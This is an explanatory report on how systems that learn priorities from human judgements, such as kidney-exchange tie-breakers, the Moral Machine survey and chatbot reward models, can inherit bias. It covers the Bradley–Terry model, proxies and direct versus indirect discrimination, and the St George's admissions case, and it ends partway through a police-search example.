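# Bias in systems that learn priorities from human judgements: how it arises and how it can be detected

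## How a machine learns priorities from human judgements

A preference-learning system is software that fits a statistical model to people's choices or ratings and then uses the model to rank or score new cases. Such systems interest hospitals, universities and public agencies, which regularly have to decide who comes first when they cannot serve everyone. The part of a system that makes this decision is its priority rule. The system learns this rule from the choices or ratings of judges, so no official writes it down. A judge is anyone whose choices the system learns from, such as a survey participant, an admissions tutor or a worker paid to compare two chatbot answers.

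The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes two other ways to automate a decision. An agency can translate its written rules into software, or it can train a model to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Learning from judgements suits decisions that people have so far made without a written rule. It is less distinct from outcome prediction than it looks, because many outcomes have no objective record, and then somebody has to judge what counts as the outcome.

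### Three sources of judgements

Researchers can ask the public, or the people with a stake in a decision, to judge hypothetical cases. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Participants imagined that they had a single kidney to give and chose between two fictional patients, for example a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who were otherwise alike. The answers became weights for breaking ties between plans that would give kidneys to the same number of people. In such a survey, researchers control what the judges see, so they can leave race out of every description, as Freedman and colleagues did. But no patient gains or loses by an answer, so people may choose differently than they would on a real ward.

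An organisation that has made decisions for years can train a model on its past professional judgements. A school that wants to automate essay grading, for example, can train a model to predict the mark a teacher would give, using essays its teachers have already marked. The old marks serve as labels, the recorded answers the model learns from. The teachers were marking to assess pupils, not to train a model, so the labels reflect whatever influenced their grading at the time, including favouritism. A model fitted to many marks can even out some of the inconsistency between teachers, but it can also produce similar marks using different criteria. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to accompany good writing but is a poor substitute for checking an essay's logic and facts.

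Companies that build chatbots pay raters to compare two answers to the same request, such as two drafts of a condolence letter, and mark the better one. *LoRe* (2025), a paper on personalising language models, describes how developers use such rankings to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, used 33,000 prompts for this step, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Leading developers now train their models in many rounds, using raters' comparisons alongside other signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers. The arithmetic for comparing texts is the same as for comparing people.

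### From choices to scores

That arithmetic is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every option i a positive number p_i, its score. When a judge chooses between i and j, the probability that i wins is its share of the two scores added together:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option with three times its rival's score wins three times out of four. Doubling every score doesn't change these win rates, because the factor of two cancels. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the analyst can set one score to 1.

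In practice the analyst knows the choices and has to work back to the scores. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 choices for each pair. The judges chose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. If p_a is 1, the odds of 63 to 37 for a over b mean that p_b would be 37/63, or about 0.59. The odds of b over c are 58 to 42, so p_c would be about 0.43. But then a should be chosen over c with probability 1/1.43, or about 70 times in 100, and the judges chose a 72 times.

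No set of scores fits all three counts. There are three counts to match but only two scores left to adjust once p_a is fixed, which is what Freedman and colleagues mean by "2 degrees of freedom". The usual remedy is maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the 300 recorded choices most probable. Here those scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

| Pair | Times the first patient won, out of 100 | Fitted probability that the first patient wins |
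|---|---|---|
| a against b | 63 | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64 |
| a against c | 72 | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 |
| b against c | 58 | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59 |

Each fitted value differs from its count by about one choice in a hundred. Lowering p_a would improve the first row and worsen the second, and the other two scores involve similar trade-offs. The fit does preserve each patient's total, apart from rounding: a won 135 of 200 comparisons, b won 95 and c won 70.

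The mismatch here is tiny, but it arises because the model assumes that the judges' preferences fit on a single scale. With eight options, there are 28 pairs and only seven free scores, so the model has more inconsistencies to average out. Suppose 60 judges in 100 prefer a to b, 60 prefer b to c, and 60 prefer c to a. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, even though a clear majority of judges preferred one option in each.

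Scores are also easy to misread, because they reflect how widely the judges agreed and not how much they thought was at stake. In another invented example, if 99 judges in 100 slightly favour one patient over another, the fitted scores will stand at 99 to 1. Freedman and colleagues note that, in their own results too, a large gap between two scores does not mean that saving one patient matters proportionally more than saving the other.

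So far the model scores only options that judges have compared. To rank anyone else, the analyst makes the score depend on a weighted sum of the person's attributes and estimates the weights from the judges' choices. Freedman and colleagues also fitted this version, with one weight each for age, drinking and general health. The model can then rank any patient whose attributes are on file, including patients quite unlike those the judges had in mind.

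A reward model gives each answer a score, r. For any two answers, the estimated probability that raters prefer the first is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r for both. Developers adjust the model until the answers that raters preferred get the higher probabilities, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic for which people must not be disadvantaged, either by law or under a principle the organisation has adopted. Acas, a British public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists nine in UK law: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* makes an exception for age, where treating people differently is not direct discrimination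 if it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. This matters in medicine, where many people think age is relevant to who should receive an organ.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, with or without hostility. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of an employer who assumes that women lack the strength for a job and so hires a man instead of a woman. Treatment based on a mistaken belief about the attribute also counts. For example, an employer who rejects a white applicant with an African-sounding name, believing he is black, commits direct race discrimination.

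Disparate impact is a worse result for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. European law has a close counterpart called indirect discrimination, the term used in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). The leading American case is Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act prohibited them even without intent to discriminate.

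An employer can defend a practice that produces a gap between groups as job-related and necessary to the business, so the gap alone does not settle whether the practice is legal. The scope of disparate-impact liability is now disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, argues that liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. However that dispute is resolved, the term "disparate impact" remains useful for describing how a rule affects different groups.

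A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The standard example is a postcode in a lending model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a system that has no data on skin colour and uses postcodes to predict who will default; where neighbourhoods are segregated, the postcode reveals much of the missing information. Several inputs can also act as a proxy together. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point out that a name on a CV can reveal a person's gender, and that a browsing history can too, even when no single page would. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore does not stop a model from acting on it.

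It can be hard to tell from averages how strong a proxy is. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes a hypothetical yes-or-no field that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of the people inside it. The field may reveal little about the group as a whole, but every "yes" identifies a member, and a flexible model can treat those people differently. Many proxies are also useful. The length of a credit history helps a lender judge risk but also correlates with age, so keeping it carries a legal risk, even though predictions would be less accurate without it.

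Proxies also make it harder to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) consider the suggestion that the EU concept of direct discrimination may apply to some algorithmic decisions. The classification matters because an organisation can try to show that indirect discrimination is objectively justified, but generally cannot use that defence for direct discrimination.

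### Three complaints that share the word "bias"

People who call a learned priority rule biased may have quite different faults in mind, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

The people making the judgements may have been prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues observe that people often show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject and would want a machine to avoid. A caseworker who rates two otherwise identical files differently because of the names on them would probably call it a mistake if they noticed. The recorded choices then do not match the caseworker's own standards, and correcting the data or the model brings the rule closer to those standards.

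Even careful, unprejudiced judges can be the wrong people to ask. Freedman and colleagues recruited their judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and warn that its workers may not represent the general population. They think a real exchange would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also concede that the right mix is not obvious, since medical training seems to help little in deciding how much a patient's small children should count. Adding more judges does not remove the need to choose whose judgements to use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a single score fitted to many evaluators' comparisons depends on how the developers sampled and combined them, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

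Judges may also sincerely hold values that other people think unjust. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Almost all of them ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting, but they disagreed about many other factors. Many would favour a patient with dependents because the transplant then helps more people, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Some would count a record of serious violent crime against a patient, while others said that it has no medical relevance or that counting it would compound biases already in the system. Wanting dependents to count is not an error that cleaner data could remove, and a perfectly representative panel would still disagree about it.

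A single rule, such as one that moves heavy drinkers down the list, can draw all three complaints. Some judges may have marked drinkers down out of a contempt, which they would not defend aloud, for the sort of person they pictured. Perhaps none of the judges had ever known anyone with an addiction. Or they may have believed, like some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, that patients should answer for conduct they knew to be risky. The learned weight on drinking could be the same in each case, so nobody can tell from the weight alone which complaint is right.

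### Two yardsticks for a learned rule

How we judge a learned rule also depends on what we compare it with. We can compare it with the human process it replaces or with a standard of justice, for instance that people in equal need should have an equal chance whatever their race. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers gave priority to 40 per cent of the eligible applicants from one group and 20 per cent of equally needy applicants from another. A learned rule that raises the second figure to 30 per cent and leaves the first unchanged is an improvement on the caseworkers but still fails to meet the standard.

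There is some evidence that using a model can reduce bias in decisions. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) cites a case in which automated screening of CVs reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates, and a policy simulation in which court judges who used risk scores would have produced smaller racial disparities than judges deciding alone. It concludes that a model can violate some measure of fairness without making final outcomes worse. Comparisons between decisions made with and without a model have to cover those final outcomes, because a person often makes the decision and may not follow the model's score.

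Barocas and colleagues reject the common comparison between a model and a single fallible person. Institutions usually make hiring, credit and admissions decisions through formal procedures, which exist because individuals are inconsistent and prone to bias. These procedures require officials to give reasons and allow applicants to point out errors and ask for a correction. A model may show smaller disparities than the average caseworker and still leave applicants worse off than they were when an office had to hear their objections.

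## Asking the public who should come first

Formal procedures can be hard to inspect too. Most working kidney exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and Freedman and colleagues say the committees that set these weights work in an ad hoc and often opaque way. One factor in the nationwide US exchange is which hospital registered the patient. In their study, members of the public instead proposed the attributes that should count, a second group chose between patients, and a computer simulated the resulting transplants. The researchers ran the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend its weights for a real exchange.

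### Which attributes should count

The study began with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each imagined that a country was writing a new policy for allocating kidneys, then named four attributes that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They set aside anything the existing American system already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept a category only if more people wanted to count it than ignore it.

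| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as a cancer prognosis | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life and its quality | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude to surgery and recovery | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues report that most participants did not find race acceptable, although they give no count for it. Criminal record was judged acceptable, based on answers from 13 people. The researchers then dropped it, along with contribution to society, because they kept only the three most popular categories, citing the sharp drop from 44 mentions of general health to 18 of dependents.

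The counts also depend on which attributes participants happened to think of. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that 30 of the participants might have agreed to consider a criminal record if asked directly. The instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, which probably raised the count for age.

### Choosing between patients

In the next stage, the researchers gave each of the three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 choices in total. Half of them saw each pair in the opposite order on the screen, so that a habit of picking the upper patient would cancel out.

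| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 30 | Frequent | None | about 63% |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 23.6% |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% |

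Heavy drinking lowered a patient's priority more than cancer did, at both ages. Being young raised it a great deal, but a 70-year-old with neither problem still ranked above a 30-year-old with both. The average participant took only seven minutes to finish the survey, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each choice.

### What the scores changed

The researchers turned the choices into Bradley–Terry scores. The most favoured profile scored 1, the next 0.236 and the least favoured 0.003. They used these scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, considering only medical compatibility. It then picks, from the plans that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score.

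Suppose two patients with blood type B each bring a donor with type A, and one patient with type A brings a donor with type B. Only one of the type B patients can take part in a swap. The standard program may pick either, depending on the software, while the new program picks the one with the higher score. The new program always chooses a plan that helps three patients over one that helps two, whatever their scores. Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores to weigh one person against several, because the survey had never asked anyone to make that comparison.

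The researchers ran the standard program and the new one 20 times each through five simulated years, with patients and donors joining and leaving the pool every day. Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard program matched every profile at roughly this rate. The new one matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured, so the scores changed who received a kidney with almost no effect on the number of transplants.

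Almost all of the change affected patients who were already hard to match, either because they had blood type O and could take a kidney only from a type O donor, or because their donor had type AB and could give to few other patients. Everyone else had similar chances under the two programs. The public's disapproval of drinking could therefore greatly reduce the chances of a drinker who was hard to match, but it had little effect on other drinkers.

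The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that the second profile scored 0.999 instead of 0.236. The results hardly changed. When a system only breaks ties, the outcome depends almost entirely on the ranking, and the strength of the preference behind it matters very little. If prejudice leads judges to favour one kind of patient by 51 to 49, that kind of patient will win a straight tie just as surely as if the split had been 94 to 6.

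### Forty million choices about driverless cars

The best-known survey of this kind is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through a website opened in 2016. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed, and the visitor decided whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another.

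Visitors saw dilemmas in sets of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two on each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. In every dilemma, the website also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

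This randomisation allowed the researchers to measure one attribute at a time. For age, they calculated

Δ = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

averaged over all the other attributes. Because the website had mixed those at random, they could not systematically favour the young or the old. The result for age was 0.49. In a dilemma that sets a young group against an old one, exactly one group survives, so a difference of 0.49 corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four.

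The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also describe weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, fit characters over unfit ones, and executives over homeless people. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, none of these preferences reversed when visitors were grouped by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

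The preference for high-status over low-status characters was stronger in countries with a wider gap between rich and poor. Awad and colleagues suggest that daily contact with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that weak egalitarian norms may produce both the inequality and the preference. The correlation cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, a car trained on answers from a very unequal country would learn to put the poor at greater risk than a car trained on answers from a more equal one.

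Awad and colleagues acknowledge that participants selected themselves, and advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. The survey's scale makes the estimates precise for the sort of person who visits such a website, but it does not remove the self-selection problem.

### A rule against personal features

A year before the survey's results appeared, a German government body had rejected several of these distinctions. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew its members from philosophy, law, the church, engineering, the car industry and consumer groups. Its ninth rule forbids distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In *World's first ethical guidelines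 for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), commission member Christoph Lütge defended the ban by appealing to human dignity, which he called inviolable.

The commission and the website's visitors disagree about age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government which refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and should expect a fierce public reaction when a driverless car kills children in such a dilemma. They do not say that governments must follow public opinion, and the commission could accept their prediction of public anger without changing its rule.

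### From a survey to a voting machine

Some of the same researchers went further and proposed using the public's answers to decide what a car should do. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. For each voter, they estimated a weight for each of 23 features, including how many men, women, female doctors or male athletes were in a group. They then averaged the weights across voters into a single set that the car could apply in a fraction of a second. The car would choose the outcome with the highest weighted total, but only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and only if the law didn't settle the choice.

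When the system chose between two outcomes using the averaged weights, its choice matched the result of a much slower simulated vote among the researchers' models of individual voters 98.2% of the time. This accuracy figure measures how closely the shortcut reproduces the simulated vote, not whether the choice was right or even whether the real voters would have agreed with it, which nobody could check. The individual models were also rough, because the average voter had made about 14 choices from which to estimate 23 weights.

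Noothigattu and colleagues see their method as a way to decide when nobody can agree on the correct ethical principles. They expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed voters to cancel out. Careless errors may well do so because they vary from voter to voter, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most voters share. The researchers themselves question whether a car should consider gender and profession when deciding who lives, and they hope later versions will add ethical or legal principles that override the vote.

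*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the wider practice of scoring a machine's ethics by how closely its choices match such surveys, because this treats survey data as a substitute for moral facts. For example, a car that sacrificed a homeless man as often as the website's visitors did would get a perfect score.

### When equal treatment is not on the menu

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick a group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format hides a preference for treating people equally. They surveyed people in the United States and Britain and gave some of them the further option of treating both groups equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when the equal option was available, 97.9% chose it.

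Wording explains part of this result. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team point out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Describing the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would make it sound much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had run a second survey to address this, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

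The team also had its own unpublished data. After the dilemmas, visitors could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning not at all. The positions chosen by 585,531 people confirmed strong preferences for saving the young and those who crossed legally. For sex and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment, in line with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. Social status was the one clear mismatch, because people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but then set the slider to treat everyone alike.

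The sliders started at a rough estimate of each visitor's preferences, based on the dilemmas the visitor had just answered. That would tend to keep people near their earlier choices. This tendency weakens the evidence on age, where people stayed on the side they started from, and strengthens the evidence on status, where they moved away from it. The team accept that the choices on status may show an implicit bias against poorer victims, and that their users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on that bias.

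Bigman and Gray make the same point using race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not show that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

### Does a public veto keep prejudice out?

The Moral Machine's designers chose to leave out race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that such an omission is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values neither reflect the culture accurately nor rest on ethical grounds. The kidney study partly answers this objection, because its participants helped decide what to exclude. A public veto of this kind can keep out a prejudice that people disown once it is named. If the Moral Machine had begun with one, the public would probably have excluded social status, and perhaps sex.

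What people veto still depends on how they are asked. In the kidney survey, 80 answers favoured counting age and 10 opposed it, and responses on the Moral Machine's sliders also favoured the young. Yet about 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally. Some of the gap may arise because kidneys and cars raise different issues. But the two car surveys also disagree with each other, and a designer who wanted a particular answer on age could get it by choosing the format.

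A veto also reflects the majority's view, so an attribute that disadvantages a minority passes if most people are comfortable with it. For instance, the people with most to lose from counting a criminal record may be too few to block it or may not be in the survey.

Excluding an attribute does not stop judges from thinking about it. For instance, the public approved drinking as a factor to consider, but contempt for the sort of person judges associate with heavy drinking can affect how they weigh it. Freedman and colleagues concede that leaving race out still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias".

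### Age and drinking

People can give weight to a patient's age for several reasons. Almost all of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation brought up age without prompting, usually because a younger patient would live longer with the kidney or come through surgery better. Eight of them used age as a rough estimate of life expectancy, so for them a doctor's forecast for the individual patient could replace age. Others may believe that a person who has already had 70 years has a weaker claim to more, which is a view about fairness that a better forecast would not change. Five of the 20 worried about discriminating by age, and two people suggested lowering the priority only of patients much older than the others.

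In the kidney study, people chose between patients aged 30 and 70 without learning how long either would live with a transplant. A preference for the younger patient could therefore reflect a belief about medical benefit, a belief about fairness, or contempt for the old, and the answers don't show which. Keswani and colleagues instead told interviewees how many years of life each patient stood to gain, but not the patients' ages. If a survey gave both, any preference for the younger of two patients with the same expected gain would have to come from something other than that gain.

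People may also blame a patient for drinking. One interviewee wanted patients to have drinking, smoking and drug use under some control before receiving a kidney, which is a concern about whether the transplant will succeed. Another made a judgement about responsibility, saying that past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had known the risk. Some disagreed with both and preferred to ask whether the patient had sought treatment for an addiction.

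The patient description in the kidney study fits all of these readings. It described the patient's drinking before diagnosis, because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list, and did not mention the chance of relapse. The researchers chose drinking as an example of behaviour that people may be able to control and that can contribute to kidney disease. Participants gave it more weight than skin cancer, which people generally see as outside a patient's control. Blame would explain this, but so would a belief, which the survey did not test, that drinkers do worse after a transplant than people whose cancer is in remission.

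Surveys about livers, where alcohol is a more familiar issue, suggest that people mainly favour medical benefit. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, 92.9% of respondents would give priority to patients with a better predicted chance of survival, and 76.5% to patients whom a model predicts will drink less. Only 21.2% would use predicted contribution to society, which suggests that rewarding good citizens was not their main aim. The study does not establish whether the answers on alcohol reflect expected benefit or responsibility.

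*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a pilot survey of 172 people in the UK, found that respondents wanted to consider a patient's past alcohol use as well as future use. This need not involve blame, because past drinking helps to predict future drinking. But someone who had a reliable forecast and still wanted to penalise past drinking would be holding the patient responsible. Using AI to help allocate livers was acceptable to 69.2% of respondents, and they tended to expect it to be more consistent and less biased than people. They were divided over whether to train it on previous decisions or program it with specific objectives.

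Giving weight to age or drinking is therefore not necessarily prejudice. Preferring patients who will benefit more is defensible, and many health systems already do it. Counting blame against patients is harder to defend, because someone must decide how far a patient was free to act differently. Several people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues were uneasy about penalising patients for things they could not control, such as obesity with a genetic or economic cause, and the same objection could be made about addiction. But some people sincerely hold the opposite view after reflection, so an organisation that excludes blame from its rule is taking a side in a moral dispute and should say so.

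### Answers that change when people talk

The interviews also raise doubts about treating a quick choice as a settled opinion. Four of the 20 people changed their minds as they talked. Two revised their view on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used it as a sign of quality of life. Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change them.

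Twenty people are too few to estimate how often the public would change its mind, but enough to show that a considered answer can differ from a first one. The kidney study could not detect this because it used a single round of rapid choices. The later answer may not always be better, however. A person may change their answer because they discovered a good reason by talking, or because their first position was awkward to defend to a stranger.

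Some interviewees distrusted their own judgement because they suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children. They hoped a machine would be more objective, but a model trained on their choices would learn the same preference unless someone corrected it.

### Correcting the judgements first

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who worked on both kidney studies, and Joshua August Skorburg have proposed making such corrections before a system uses people's judgements. They identify ignorance, confusion and bias as common sources of moral error, and want to build the system on an estimate of what people would decide if they knew the relevant facts, understood the question and were free of bias. The proposal is attractive because it starts from the public's values without requiring designers to copy every mistake people make in applying them.

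Ignorance is the easiest to deal with. A participant may have given the patient with skin cancer lower priority because they wrongly believed the disease would soon return. Freedman and colleagues say that people making these choices for a real exchange should have access to expert advice on such questions. If the participant chooses differently after hearing the prognosis, their first answer was a mistake by their own standards. Experts who disagree about a prognosis can argue from evidence.

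An analyst can often detect confusion in the data without having a view on who deserves a kidney. For example, no ranking can fit the answers of a person who prefers patient a to b, b to c, and c to a, and a person who picks whichever patient is at the top of the screen is not judging the patients. Correcting circular preferences is harder than spotting them, because the analyst cannot tell which of the three answers the person would withdraw. Some apparent inconsistencies also have reasons behind them. Two of the interviewees thought that dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young, so they could consistently count dependents in one case and not in another.

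Correcting for bias raises the question of who has the authority to decide which preferences are errors. One possible test is whether the judges would disown the influence. By that test, the preference for high-status characters in the Moral Machine was an error for many visitors, since they rejected it on the sliders, but the preference for the young mostly was not. Under the German commission's rule, both preferences are unacceptable, however many people endorse them. A designer who corrects for bias has to choose between these standards or find another one, and asking the public does not make the choice easier, because the dispute is about when the public is wrong.

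The choice can alter the final rule. Suppose 100 judges decide between two patients who differ only in occupation, and 70 choose the surgeon over the cleaner. The analyst then asks all of them whether occupation should count. Of the 70 who chose the surgeon, 50 say it should not, and so do 26 of the 30 who chose the cleaner. If the analyst splits those 76 votes evenly, each patient gets 38. The remaining 20 votes for the surgeon and 4 for the cleaner bring the totals to 58 and 42. If an outside rule forbids any use of occupation, the analyst splits all 100 votes evenly and each patient gets 50.

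Correcting the judges by their own standards has removed most of the surgeon's lead, but this would make almost no difference in a kidney exchange that uses scores only to break ties. The surgeon still ranks first, and so gets the kidney whenever the two are tied, because among the judges who think occupation should count, 20 favour the surgeon and 4 favour the cleaner. Only the outside rule, which somebody other than the judges has to impose, gives the cleaner an equal chance.

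## Copying past decisions, and when prejudice is inherited

An organisation that copies its own past decisions usually has only the old files and the results, whereas researchers who run a survey can go back and ask the judges whether an attribute should have counted. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first screening of student applications. He assessed applications himself and found the reading slow. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped that a program would treat applicants more consistently than he and his colleagues did.

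Most rejections happened at this stage. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported about 12 applicants for each of the school's 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those.

By 1979, Franglen had studied how the assessors made their choices and adjusted the program until its scores agreed with the selection panel's gradings 90–95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the panel. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

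The application form did not ask about race, so the program classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

The editorial stresses that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, whereas a modern preference-learning system would estimate its weights from the files, but both are designed to reproduce the panel's decisions. This is also why the 1979 test did not reveal the prejudice. Suppose prejudice led the panel to deny interviews to 60 applicants each year and give those interviews to 60 others. A program that copied everything except this prejudice would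 have disagreed with the panel on 120 of the 2,000 applicants, or 6%. It would have been fairer, but would have scored lower on agreement than a program that copied the prejudice too.

Several people at the school had a chance to stop it. Some staff reviewed the program and noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions and would make little difference. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls in a blog post that a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

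In November 1986 Collier passed Evans's open door while Evans was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

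Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. This was direct discrimination, because the program worked out each applicant's race and then marked some applicants down for it. IEEE Spectrum points out that racial and sexual discrimination was widespread in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught because its program gave the commission concrete evidence.

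### A biased rule at a school with a good record

St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) attributes this to clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. The program did not control this route, and good exam grades let many people in through it. Of the non-Caucasian students who got in, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

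The make-up of the student body therefore revealed little about the screening. This would have been true even without clearing, because nobody knew how many people from each group had applied. If 12% of a school's students come from minorities, its record looks very different when minorities make up 12% of applicants than when they make up 30%.

The commission therefore recommended that the application form include a question on racial origin. The editorial calls it ironic that the form had to identify minorities to protect their interests. The national admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990, at the commission's request.

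*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* examined 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, 26.3% of whom came from ethnic minorities. On average, the minority applicants had weaker qualifications and applied later. After allowing for this and some other differences, they were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names on the forms. St George's had scrapped its program by then, but scrapping a program that copies a prejudice does not remove the people it learned from.

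### When prejudice goes into reverse

St George's clearly fits the common belief known as "bias in, bias out", that a system trained on prejudiced decisions will be prejudiced too. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) show that this belief holds for some training methods but not others. With one common method, the more prejudiced the original decisions were against a group, the more favourably the model treats that group.

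Their main example is a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian. The officer estimates the probability that the person is carrying contraband and searches if it is at least c, the cost of a search when a successful one is worth 1. A prejudiced officer acts as though searching people from one group brings an extra reward, τ (the Greek letter tau). The officer then searches members of that group whenever

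estimated probability ≥ c − τ

and applies the ordinary threshold, c, to everyone else. A larger τ means more prejudice and a lower threshold.

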